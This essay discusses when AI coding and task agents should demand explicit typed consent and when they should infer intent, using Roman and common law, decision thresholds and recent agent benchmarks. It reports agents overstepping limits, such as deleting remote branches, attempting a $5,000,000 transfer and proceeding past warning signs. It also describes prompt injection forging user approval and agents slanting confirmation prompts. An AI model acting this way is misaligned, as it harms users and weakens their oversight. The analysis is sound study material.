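# When an AI agent should require explicit consent in a set form, and when it should infer what the user wants

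## What formal consent is and what it is for

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can run commands, edit files and send messages as well as answer questions. The person it acts for, whose consent is in question, is the principal. (Both terms come from law, where the agent is a human representative.) Principals rarely spell out everything they want, so an agent spends much of its effort on intent inference, which means working out from words and context what the principal would like done. The alternative is formal consent, which counts only if the principal gives it in a prescribed way, such as set words, a signature or a typed name. The exact words or act required are called the formula. Lawyers have argued since Roman times over whether to infer intent or require formal consent, because the question arises with promises, gifts and wills.

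A programmer might type "clean up my old branches" to an agent with access to her code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and it may have one copy on her own machine (a local branch) and another on a server she shares with colleagues (a remote branch). Deleting the local copy usually does little harm, but deleting the remote one can destroy a colleague's unfinished work.

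An agent that infers intent would look at the list and decide what "old" means, perhaps unchanged for three months or already merged into the main code. It would also decide whether "my" covers the branches she created or every branch in a repository she owns, then delete the branches that fit. If it guesses well, she gets a tidy repository after typing five words. An agent that requires a form would interpret her request the same way, but before deleting anything it would send a confirmation request, a message in which the agent describes an action and waits for the principal's answer. The message might list nine local and four remote branches and ask her to type "delete 13 branches". If she wrote "sure, go ahead", the agent would keep waiting, because that is not the required formula.

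Agents do guess wrong in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes a case from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local ones. (In auto mode, a classifier checks such deletions.) This is over-inference, which means treating evidence of a goal, or consent to something else, as consent to the action. The user did want fewer branches, but Anthropic distinguishes an action the user authorised from one merely related to the user's goal.

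The scope of a consent is the set of actions, targets and amounts it covers, and "clean up" specifies none of these. "You may delete remote branches that I created" would be much better because it names the action and the targets. This is an express grant, which means the principal has named the kind of action they authorize and the agent doesn't have to infer it from general words. It is still not a formula, since any sentence with the same meaning would do.

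Formal consent can also fail through literalism, which means holding to the form or the exact words when the principal clearly wants something different. Suppose the programmer answers "yes, all thirteen, local and remote, delete them", and the agent replies that the phrase must be "delete 13 branches". The reply annoys her without preventing any mistake.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

"The agent needs a typed yes" can mean that the typed yes is necessary, so there is no consent without it, whatever else the principal has said or done. It can also mean that the typed yes is sufficient, so typing it gives consent whatever the principal had in mind. People arguing about confirmation prompts tend to shift from one meaning to the other.

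The Roman *stipulatio*, a binding promise made by a spoken question and a matching spoken answer, illustrates both claims. Gaius, in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook, lists the pairs of phrases, among them "Wilt thou convey?" and "I will convey". The most solemn pair, *dari spondes? spondeo* ("do you solemnly promise?", "I solemnly promise"), was valid only between Roman citizens. Foreigners could use the others, even in Greek.

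A stipulation was valid only if it followed the required form. According to Gaius, a promise was void if one man asked for ten thousand sesterces and the other promised five thousand, or if the answer to an unconditional question was conditional. People who could not speak could not make a stipulation, and neither could the deaf, because each party had to hear the other. A mute man could still want to promise and make that wish plain, but he could not complete the form. In a later ruling by the jurist Ulpian, which Scott (1932) translates from Justinian's sixth-century compilation in *The Digest or Pandects*, a person who answers "Will you pay?" with "Why not?" is bound, but one who assents without speaking is not.

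Using the set form was also enough, or very nearly enough, to create an obligation. In the fourth book of the same second-century textbook, a lender obtains a promise of repayment in due form and then never hands over the loan. Under the old civil law the borrower owed the money because he had said the words. The magistrates found that unjust and gave him a defence of fraud. The *Digest*, in Scott's translation, has a milder case, in which a man obtains a formal promise of what he takes to be gold, and it turns out to be brass. The promise stands, and he is entitled to the brass. He can sue for fraud only if the other party knew of the mistake.

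A typed "yes" works the same way. If the agent can't act without one, it must ignore a plain "please get rid of them". If a typed "yes" is always enough, then a "yes" to a message that listed the wrong branches authorizes the agent to delete them, and the rule will need an exception like the defence of fraud.

A designer can make a set form necessary for consent, sufficient for it, or both. The wax seal of English common law was sufficient but not necessary. A promise in a sealed document bound the promisor even if he got nothing in return, but an unsealed promise could also bind him if it was part of a bargain. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a free contracts casebook, reprints *In re Greene*, a 1930 New York case in which a married man had promised under seal to pay his former lover $1,000 a month. The judge remarked that the seal would have decided the case in her favour a hundred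 years earlier. He refused to enforce the promise because New York by then treated a seal only as presumptive evidence of a bargain, and there had been none. A form that is necessary but not sufficient suits a deletion command well. The agent does nothing without the typed words, and even with them it checks that the command it is about to run matches the list the principal saw.

Roman jurists disagreed about how closely an answer had to match the question. Gaius held that a promise of five in answer to a question about ten was void. Ulpian, in the passage that Scott translates, held that it was valid for five, and that a promise of twenty in answer to ten was valid for ten, because both parties had agreed to at least that much. An agent faces the same choice when it proposes to delete thirteen branches and the user replies "just the nine local ones". Ulpian's rule seems obviously right there,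 because the nine are among the thirteen. He did not extend it to answers that added a condition or changed the date. Those bound nobody unless the questioner accepted the change at once, which created a new stipulation.

The textbook's fourth book also contains a story about an old Roman lawsuit, which shows what can happen when a required form is applied with no flexibility. In the early procedure, a plaintiff had to speak words that followed the statute. A man sued because someone had cut down his vines, and in his claim he called them vines. He lost his case, and his right with it, because the Twelve Tables, the early Roman code, gave an action for cutting down "trees". The court understood him, and the law counted vines as trees for this purpose, so he would have won if he had said "trees".

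Procedures of this kind became discredited because the smallest mistake lost the case, and legislation replaced them with written instructions, called formulas, that a magistrate issued to the judge. The new procedure was about as formal, but the magistrate fixed the wording only at the end of a hearing at which both sides had spoken, so a litigant was unlikely to lose because of his opening sentence. An agent can easily offer similar protection. When the principal says something close to the required wording, the agent can tell her what is missing and let her try again. Mistakes in wills are harder to fix because the one person who could correct them is dead by the time anyone notices. Some courts therefore apply substantial compliance (a nearly correct form is enough if it serves the purposes of the form) or harmless error (strong evidence of the intention excuses the defect).

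### Whether consent is in the mind or in the message

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must express consent in order to give it. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander, American legal theorists who published a pair of articles under the title *The Moral Magic of Consent* in 1996, hold that consent is a state of mind and that words and gestures are only evidence of it. For Hurd, it is an intention that the other person do the act. Alexander requires less, roughly a decision to give up one's objection. Tom Dougherty argued in *Yes Means Yes* (2015) that consent requires communication, so a person who has expressed nothing to the other party has not consented, whatever she privately wants.

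Suppose an agent is certain, and right, that the programmer wants the four remote branches gone. She hasn't told it so, but it has read her private notes, in which she complains about the branches by name. On the state-of-mind view, if her attitude really amounts to consent, deleting them does her no wrong, and the only question is how good the agent's evidence was. (An agent with poor evidence would still be reckless, even if it guessed right.) On the communicative view, the agent has a correct belief about what she wants but no permission to act on it. She has kept the decision to herself, and her authority over the repository includes choosing whether and when to hand it over.

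The two views differ less in practice than this suggests, because the state-of-mind view still requires the person to have actually given up her objection, if only in her head. Someone who would agree if asked has not yet done that. The user in the branches incident may never have thought about the remote copies, in which case she had no state of mind about them for the agent to detect, however well it could predict her answer. So even Hurd and Alexander's view does not permit an agent to act on predicted approval.

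Dougherty's view that consent is communication doesn't require a formula either. "Get rid of them" communicates consent perfectly well, and so does a nod. The case for requiring particular typed words has to rest on what set forms are useful for, and both sides can accept that kind of argument. A formula is unusually good evidence of consent if consent is a state of mind, and it is hard to misread if consent is communication.

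### What a form does for the people who use it

The standard legal account of why forms are useful comes from two 1941 papers: *Consideration and Form*, on contracts, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers*, on gifts and wills, by Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson. Fuller identified three functions of forms: evidentiary, cautionary and channelling. (CALI lists four, counting a "deterrent" function separately from the cautionary one.) Gulliver and Tilson added protection of the person who makes the gift. In *Gifts, Bargains, and Form*, Baron (1989) reports that scholars of gifts and wills had accepted this account so widely that formal rules no longer looked like a choice.

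The most obvious function of a form is evidentiary, since it leaves proof behind. The English Statute of Frauds of 1677 made certain contracts enforceable only if they were in writing, so that no one could win in court by inventing a spoken agreement. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, Kennedy (1976) distinguishes proof that a transaction took place from proof of what consequences the parties meant it to have.

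That distinction matters for an agent that keeps a full log. The log proves that the programmer typed "clean up my old branches" at 14:03 and that the agent deleted four remote branches at 14:04, so for most purposes nobody needs a set form of words to prove either. But the log doesn't show whether she meant to include the remote branches. A typed "delete 4 remote branches" would have made that clear. Good logging therefore takes over half of the evidentiary function of formal consent, which is proving what was said and done. It leaves the half that people argue about, which is proving what the user meant.

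The cautionary function is to make people stop and think. Melting wax onto a document and pressing a seal into it took enough trouble that a person was unlikely to do it absent-mindedly. A form can remain in use after it has lost this effect. In a passage that CALI reprints, the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg describes how the seal was reduced to a printed "L.S." or a scrawl that few signers understand, if they notice it at all. He concluded in 1982 that the rule making sealed promises enforceable had become untenable. By then about two-thirds of American states had changed it by statute.

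A log doesn't make the principal careful, because it records her "yes" only after she has given it, whether or not she thought about it. She must be at the keyboard to exercise caution, but she can still approve an action there without thinking. Confirmation requests become less effective through habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as similar prompts recur. The catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a person stops when an agent asks her to confirm them, measures this loss. A form with a catch rate near zero has become an empty formality, like the printed "L.S." that replaced the wax seal, even if every user completes it correctly.

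Channelling is the least obvious of Fuller's functions. He compared legal forms to language. A speaker has to put vague thoughts into conventional words before anyone else can understand them, and someone planning a transaction has to put a vague aim into a form that courts recognise, such as a lease or a sealed contract. In return, he knows what legal effect it will have. For an agent and its principal, a known form lets both sides tell which sentences authorise action. The programmer can say "these branches are a disgrace, I should delete the lot" and be sure that the agent won't act on it, because she has not typed the formula. The formula therefore protects people who are only talking, though people tend to see formulas as a burden on those who want to act.

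Logs do not replace the channelling function of form, which is to settle what words mean before anyone acts on them. Channelling is less necessary when the user is present, because the agent can ask what she meant. A court reading a dead man's letter cannot ask whether he meant it as a will, but an agent can ask a programmer whether she was serious, provided she is there and answering takes little effort. This does not work at three in the morning, halfway through a long job. Fuller also cautioned that forms are safe only for people who know what the forms do. A principal who does not know that "ok" counts as approval gains nothing from the form and may approve something by accident.

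The protective function guards the person who consents against other people. The usual example is a will. Someone who wants an inheritance can pressure a sick relative, guide her hand, or forge her signature afterwards, and requiring witnesses makes all of this harder. An agent faces a newer kind of forgery called prompt injection, in which an attacker writes, in a file or web page the agent will read, that the user has already approved a deletion. A set phrase helps if the agent accepts it only when the user types it. If the agent accepts the phrase wherever it appears, forgery becomes easier because the attacker knows exactly what to write.

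A log lets people discover the forgery later, but it does not restore the branches. Having the principal present helps only if the approval has to go through her. Pressure can also come from how the request is written. Wills lawyers would recognise this problem, because the party who wants the signature often drafts the document. An agent trying to finish its task writes its own confirmation request, and can word it so that "yes" is the easy answer.

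A full log and a present principal remove much of the case for requiring forms as evidence, but much less of the case for requiring them for caution, channelling or protection. This assumes that forms serve these purposes, which Baron gives some reason to doubt. When she traced the requirements for gifts and wills to their origins, she found it hard to connect those origins with the purposes. She concluded that forms may serve them, but that nobody seems to have adopted forms for that reason. She also thought the account oddly assumes that people are deceitful when they give and trustworthy when they trade. And she kept returning to the problem that this body of law is meant to carry out people's intentions, yet its requirements often defeat those intentions.

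Her history does not refute the functional account, since a practice can be useful for reasons its founders never had. But it should worry anyone who designs a new form by copying the look of an old one. A red dialog box with a text field resembles a solemn act but may not make anyone think, and experiments can settle whether it does.

### Rules, standards and the cases that do not fit

Even when a form serves its purpose, someone must decide how rigidly to apply it. Kennedy treats this as part of a general choice between rules and standards. A rule requires an official to respond in a fixed way to a list of easily recognised facts. A standard names the goal itself, such as good faith or reasonable care, and leaves the official to judge whether the case meets it. "Delete a remote branch only after the user has typed its name" is a rule, while "Delete a remote branch only if the user really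 wants it gone" is a standard, which an agent follows by inferring the user's intent.

Rules restrain officials who would otherwise act on bias or worse, and they let people know in advance how they will be treated. But rules fit some cases poorly. Kennedy's example is the age of majority. Suppose the law denies young people the power to make contracts because the immature lack free will, and draws the line at 21. The rule is over-inclusive because some people under 21 have good judgement and still lose the power, and under-inclusive because some people over 21 have none and keep it. Kennedy says the rule therefore requires officials to be arbitrary. People choose it because they expect officials to do worse when assessing each person's free will directly.

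A judge who applies a strict form will refuse to enforce some contracts that the parties meant to be binding, and will enforce some terms that one or both of them never intended. Kennedy calls the refusals under-inclusion and the unwanted enforcement over-inclusion. They correspond to the two claims about the *stipulatio*, since treating the formula as necessary produces the refusals and treating it as sufficient produces the unwanted enforcement. Similarly, an agent that insists on a typed branch name will keep some branches that its principal plainly wanted deleted, and will delete the one whose name she typed by mistake. A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but cannot eliminate both by rewording the rule.

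Such errors serve no purpose in a formality, because the lawmaker has no opinion on whether two people should make a contract and wants to follow their wishes. It ignores wishes expressed in the wrong form, which Kennedy calls the "sanction of nullity", only to make people aware of what they are doing and clear about it. A law against theft, by contrast, aims to reduce theft. A confirmation request is a formality as long as its designer does not mind which answer the user gives. If a company makes users type a tedious sentence because it would prefer that nobody deleted remote branches, it should judge the requirement as a deterrent. Formalities and deterrents are easy to confuse because, as Kennedy points out, every form burdens its users, and it is often unclear whether the lawmaker wanted the burden to discourage them.

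The argument for strictness is that people adapt. Both parties to a contract want the judge to understand them, so they will learn a form that is simple and reliable, and cases where the form doesn't match what they intended will become rare. Kennedy reports the comparison with a railway, where fewer passengers miss the train if they know that the driver will not wait. If judges rescue careless parties, being careful no longer brings an advantage, so everybody becomes a little sloppier and judges have to rescue even more people.

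Whether people adapt to a required form depends on who they are. In Kennedy's account, dealers on a produce exchange handle exact formal language easily. Poor consumers may be unable to use it at all. Business people in between often choose not to learn the technicalities, which is rational because lawyers cost money. When skill is this uneven, a strict form favors those who know it. Users of agents vary just as much. A developer who deletes branches every week will learn any formula within days, but someone who asks an agent once to tidy a photo library will not. Unlike a legislature, an agent can print the required words in its request, so users have almost nothing to learn. But this also removes some of the caution, because copying a phrase takes less thought than composing one.

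Strict forms are hard to keep strict. The more mechanical a rule is, the harder it is to apply when the result is absurd, and judges who cannot accept the result make an exception, stretch the facts, or find a counter-rule such as waiver. Each evasion makes it look more unjust to enforce the rule the next time. Kennedy thinks the result can be worse than an openly flexible standard, because nobody can tell any longer which forms still count. A language model that applies its own confirmation rule could plausibly drift in the same way. It can recognize when a user who says "you know what I meant" is sincere, and each exception it makes weakens the formula a little. The obvious remedy is to have ordinary code enforce the rule instead of the model, because code will not make exceptions for sincere users.

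A rule's breadth matters as well as its strictness. One broad rule, such as requiring a typed "yes" before any deletion, is easy to remember but fits badly, because it covers temporary files as well as a colleague's work. Many narrow rules fit individual cases better but create more disputes about which rule applies. Kennedy gives the hypothetical example of a different age of capacity for voting, drinking, driving and marrying. Similarly, if a repository has one procedure for local branches and another for remote ones, it will be unclear which applies to a branch that exists in both places.

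The article's discussion of delegation bears most directly on agents. A court may suspect that the police undervalue suspects' rights. If it could review every interrogation itself, it might well prefer a standard. It cannot, so it sets a rule that officers must recite a warning before they ask questions, because a standard may have no effect when the delegate applying it does not share the court's priorities. Someone who sets an agent to work for eight hours is in a similar position. She will not see most of its judgements about what she wanted, but she can easily check whether it obtained a typed "yes".

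Kennedy adds that this does not always favour rules. Where review is easy, a superior may get more of what it wants from a vague standard, because a subordinate who fears reversal will attend to every hint of the superior's wishes. A clear rule leaves the subordinate free to act as it likes in whatever the rule does not cover. For example, an agent whose only instruction is to get a typed "yes" before it deletes a branch could overwrite the branch with an empty one, without asking, and still comply with the wording of that instruction.

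## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

A confirmation request takes up the principal's time even when the agent was about to do the right thing, which is usually the case. Asking before every command would make the agent slower than doing the work by hand, but an agent that never asked would eventually make a serious mistake, such as deleting a colleague's branch. A decision-theoretic approach is to ask when the loss a question is likely to prevent outweighs the burden it puts on the principal, though both are hard to estimate.

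### Horvitz's thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a question was worth asking in LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted an appointment, or drafted one without asking.

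To choose among these, Horvitz gives every outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Suppose at first that the program can only act or do nothing, and let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. The expected utility of acting is *p* times the utility of a wanted action, plus (1 − *p*) times the utility of an unwanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Acting looks better as *p* rises, and at some threshold, *p\**, the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving gives

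*p\** = *h* / (*h* + *g*)

where *h* is the harm of an unwanted action and *g* is the gain from a wanted one, both compared with doing nothing. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is at least 90% sure.

The value of asking usually falls between that of acting and that of doing nothing. A needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted action would, but if she wants the service, she would rather have it without the question. In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if she doesn't, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7. If *p* is the probability that she wants the service, the program should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.875, and act when it is higher.

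The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window disrupts a user more when she is deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold falls. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. It could also attempt less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week instead of guessing an hour. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether to delete a branch can archive it, which makes a wrong guess much less harmful and may make the question unnecessary.

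*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and subtracts the user's effort in answering, so nobody has to tune a confidence threshold for each task. In tests on the game of twenty questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

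Horvitz's graph assigns a single utility to the outcome of asking, so it doesn't show how well the question works. This did little harm in LookOut, because people generally know whether they want an appointment. But a programmer who has to approve a list of thirteen branches may say yes without noticing that one of them isn't hers.

### A rule that includes the catch rate

Suppose the agent has settled on an action and is deciding whether to ask first. Six quantities matter:

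- *q*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action runs
- *d*, the catch rate
- *c*, the cost of asking
- *f*, the chance that the principal's answer blocks a right action
- *B*, the loss from blocking it

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it asks, the principal pays *c* for certain. A wrong action still gets past her with probability 1 − *d*, which leaves an expected loss of *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. And sometimes she stops an action that was right, which adds (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*. Asking pays when these three amounts add up to less than *q* × *L*, and that simplifies to

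*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is what the question saves by catching mistakes. The right side contains the cost of asking and the cost of false alarms.

Suppose an agent is wrong once in a hundred times (*q* = 0.01), and a question costs the principal fifty cents, or thirty seconds of her time at $60 an hour. This example ignores false alarms for now (*f* = 0). If she catches 17% of wrong actions, asking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $294. If she catches only 5%, the loss has to exceed $1,000, and if she catches 75.8%, about $66 is enough. These catch rates come from different studies of people checking prompts and outputs, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't show which kind of prompt works better. How well people check matters as much as how often the agent errs, since raising the catch rate from 5% to 75.8% lowers the threshold as much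 as making the agent fifteen times less reliable would.

False alarms slightly raise the loss at which a question becomes worth asking. If the principal wrongly refuses 2% of correct actions and each refusal costs her $5, the right-hand side grows by about ten cents, and the break-even loss at a 17% catch rate rises from $294 to about $352. With a strict formula, *f* also has to include the times when she plainly agrees but the agent rejects her wording.

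The same reasoning tells a designer when to require a formula instead of an ordinary question. A formula such as typing the names of the branches costs more and, if it works, catches more. Leaving false alarms aside, it beats the ordinary question when

*q* × (gain in *d*) × *L* > added cost

Suppose the ordinary question costs $0.50 and catches 17%, while the formula costs $1.50 and catches 75.8%. With *q* at 0.01, the formula pays for itself when the loss exceeds about $198, and the ordinary question only when it exceeds about $294. The ordinary question is never the best choice, because the formula is better than it for any loss above about $170. The agent should therefore act without asking when less than $198 is at stake and require the formula when more is. The ordinary question can be the best choice only if the formula costs more than about $2.23, because then the ordinary question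 catches more per dollar. If the formula costs $4, the ordinary question is best for losses between $294 and about $595.

This result suggests that the usual "Proceed? yes/no" prompt may be worse than either asking nothing or asking a question that takes more effort to answer, if people answer it without looking. Real catch rates for a given form of words could be far lower than 75.8%, so a designer should measure them before relying on this result.

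The rule also evaluates each question as if it were the only one. Because of habituation, a question about a temporary file makes the principal a little less likely to read the next one, which may be about a colleague's branch. If a stream of trivial questions lowers her catch rate from 17% to 5%, the important questions lose more than two-thirds of their value, and the rule should count that loss against the trivial ones. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) addresses this by giving the agent an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per task. Within the budget, the agent's score is the task reward minus a penalty for using the user's attention, with extra penalties for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to be useful.

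### Where to put the questions in a long task

An agent that works through sixteen steps has to decide when to ask as well as whether to. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People who checked only at the end followed a regular cycle. They looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end.

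Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for the whole cycle. Its inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right, the time a user takes to confirm a result, the time to inspect one past step during diagnosis, and the time the agent takes to redo a step. The time to explain a correction doesn't affect the choice, because every error needs correcting whenever the user finds it. For the stretch between any two checkpoints, the model adds the time for one confirmation to the expected time for diagnosis and rework, weighting each possible position of the first error by its probability. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. Longer gaps mean fewer confirmations, but each error takes longer to find and repair, so checks cluster around unreliable steps. In one five-step example, the first two steps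 succeed 70% of the time and the last two 85%, and all the times are equal. The best schedule places checks close together over the early steps and lets the last two run without a check between them.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. With the checkpoints, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Almost all of the reduction came from early mistakes. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was near the end.

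These figures probably overstate the benefit of the checkpoints. Every run in the paired comparison contained an error, but the model's assumed accuracies imply that about a third of runs would have none, and in those runs an extra check only takes time. The model also assumes a catch rate of 100%, meaning that users who look at a wrong result always recognise it, but in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

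A bigger limitation is that the model measures only time. As agents improve, the model places fewer checks, and when each of sixteen steps is 99% reliable, it leaves only one confirmation, at the end. About 15% of such runs would still contain a mistake. A final check is enough if the agent put the wrong brand of pasta in a shopping cart, because it can redo the step, but the check comes too late if the agent emailed the wrong person or deleted a branch with no backup. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

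### Whether the agent can estimate its own chance of error

Horvitz's thresholds and the rule above both need a probability, which the agent usually has to estimate itself. It uses the same judgement to choose the branches and to estimate how likely that choice is to be wrong. If it misreads "old branches" with full confidence, it will set *q* near zero and not ask.

Agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict their success before, during and after tasks, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Such an agent puts *q* at 0.23 when the true figure is 0.78, so it would ask only when the possible loss was more than three times the size that should prompt a question. Telling the agent to look for bugs in its own work gave the best-calibrated estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition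 for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than actual success, across three methods of eliciting it. The scores were still useful for ranking, so an agent limited to five questions could use them to pick the five most doubtful actions, but it could not put them into the formula without correcting them first.

A model that can recognise an ambiguity may still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, with no film specified. Most of the models identified a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. But when simply asked to answer, the models nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on only about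 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant documents. The models tested were from the older GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, and a wrong answer to a trivia question usually does little harm.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 mostly newer models, from GPT-4o up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks with tools. They built 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because a parameter is missing or two records conflict. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acts would score zero on this paired measure, as would one that always asks.

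Under the rule, caution should increase as *L* grows, but the models showed no sign of this. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only called for a report. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared partway through a task, the agent had seen it in a tool's output and carried on anyway. *AM-Bench* (2026) found similar behavior in the model GLM-5.3, which stopped short of a final action in only 2.9% of runs when the instructions left out a constraint. Missing constraints led it to expose sensitive data more often than any other gap in the instructions.

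Newer models ask more questions, but often about the wrong things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested four models on 43 planning problems in which a person or a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. In one problem, a van must be back at the depot by 10:00, which changes the best route. Another van must be back by 10:40, which seems equally important but doesn't affect the plan. The researchers calculated exactly what each fact was worth by solving the problem with and without it. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that only seemed to matter. On the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three, asked roughly eleven questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Across all tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The operators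 were instructed to answer only questions about specific objects, so an agent learned nothing by asking "anything else I should know?" Real colleagues would be more forthcoming, so the test is probably harder than real work in that respect.

People's answers can be incomplete too. When human participants in the same study rejected a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it. The rule assumes that catching a mistake avoids the whole loss, but after a bare "no" the agent may just propose another wrong action.

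So making agents ask more is not enough. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on web tasks for simulated users with different backgrounds. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its average completion score on these users' requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks whose original instructions were complete, the compulsory question made results worse, partly because the simulated user replied with requirements that the task didn't contain. Some of that is due to the simulator, but real people also invent preferences when asked.

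Records of past actions are a better source for *q*. A company that logs how often users reverse each kind of action can estimate its error rate without relying on the model's confidence. It might find, for example, that one remote deletion in a hundred is wrong. The model's confidence can then help rank cases within each kind. The log will still miss errors that nobody noticed.

### Rare and very large losses

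A record of past errors gives a poor estimate of *L*. Suppose a wrong deletion usually costs $50 of recovery work, but one in 500 destroys something worth $200,000. The average loss is then about $450, and $400 of that comes from the rare case. At a catch rate of 17%, asking is clearly worthwhile. But if a company has records of 10,000 deletions, 100 of them wrong, there is about an 82% chance that none of the 100 was the rare case. The company would then put *L* at $50 and conclude that its agent shouldn't ask.

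The catch rate in the formula is also an average, and it may mostly reflect errors that matter little. If there are several kinds of error, the expected loss that asking prevents is the sum of *q* × *d* × *L* over all of them. A prompt that catches nearly every trivial slip but misses the catastrophic one has a high overall catch rate but prevents very little loss. When one kind of error accounts for most of the expected loss, a designer should test whether people notice that kind.

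When the possible loss is very large, the agent doesn't need a good estimate of *q*. In a task from Liu and colleagues where the right course was to hold back, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. If a question costs fifty cents and has a catch rate of 17%, asking about such a transfer is worth the cost unless the agent is wrong less than about once in 1.7 million times. No agent has a record that would support that claim. At the other extreme, a temporary file worth a few cents never justifies a question, however unsure the agent is. The agent's estimate of its own reliability affects the decision only between these extremes, so it makes sense to decide the extreme cases in advance, by type of action, and calculate only for the cases in between.

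### When the principal wants to make the decision herself

If *q* is zero, the rule never recommends a question, so an agent that always guessed right would never ask. That is fine for many chores, but it seems wrong for the programmer who wants to decide for herself whether her colleague's branch is deleted, perhaps because she will have to explain it to him. A correct guess gives her the result she would have chosen without letting her make the choice. On Dougherty's view of consent, it also doesn't give the agent permission.

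*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a general version of the value-of-information calculation, lists authorization separately from belief among the things an answer can change. An answer that tells the agent nothing new can therefore still be worth having if it authorizes the action. One could add a term to the calculation for the value of the user making the decision herself, but its size would be hard to learn from outcomes, because the branch is deleted either way, whether she chose to delete it or the agent correctly guessed that she would.

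Users sometimes explicitly ask to be consulted. In 11.2% of the cases where Li and colleagues recorded a lower score than for the original instruction, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review before the final step. The agent had stopped as requested, and the automatic checker marked it as a failure. Agents that skip the question will score better on such a benchmark. But these users also want the task finished. In one hiring task, a simulated client asked for a fixed price before any offer went out, and two agents stopped with the offer unsent. The client rated one agent five out of five. She rated the other two out of five because she still wanted the hire to go through.

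## Choosing which actions need express words

A designer can settle the easiest cases in advance, without estimating probabilities, by listing the kinds of action an agent may take only with the principal's express authority. The list should include a $5,000,000 transfer but not the deletion of a temporary file. Lawyers have written such lists for centuries and have learned which entries work badly.

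### Promises the law wants in writing

The best-known list is in the Statute of Frauds, the English law of 1677 against invented spoken contracts. It covered six kinds of agreement:

- an executor's promise to pay a dead person's debts out of his own money
- a guarantee, meaning a promise to pay someone else's debt if that person does not
- a promise of money or property in return for a marriage
- a contract to sell land or an interest in land
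- an agreement that the parties were not going to carry out within a year
- a sale of goods for £10 or more, unless the buyer had already taken some of the goods or paid part of the price

Anyone suing on one of these agreements needed a written note of it, signed by the defendant or the defendant's agent.

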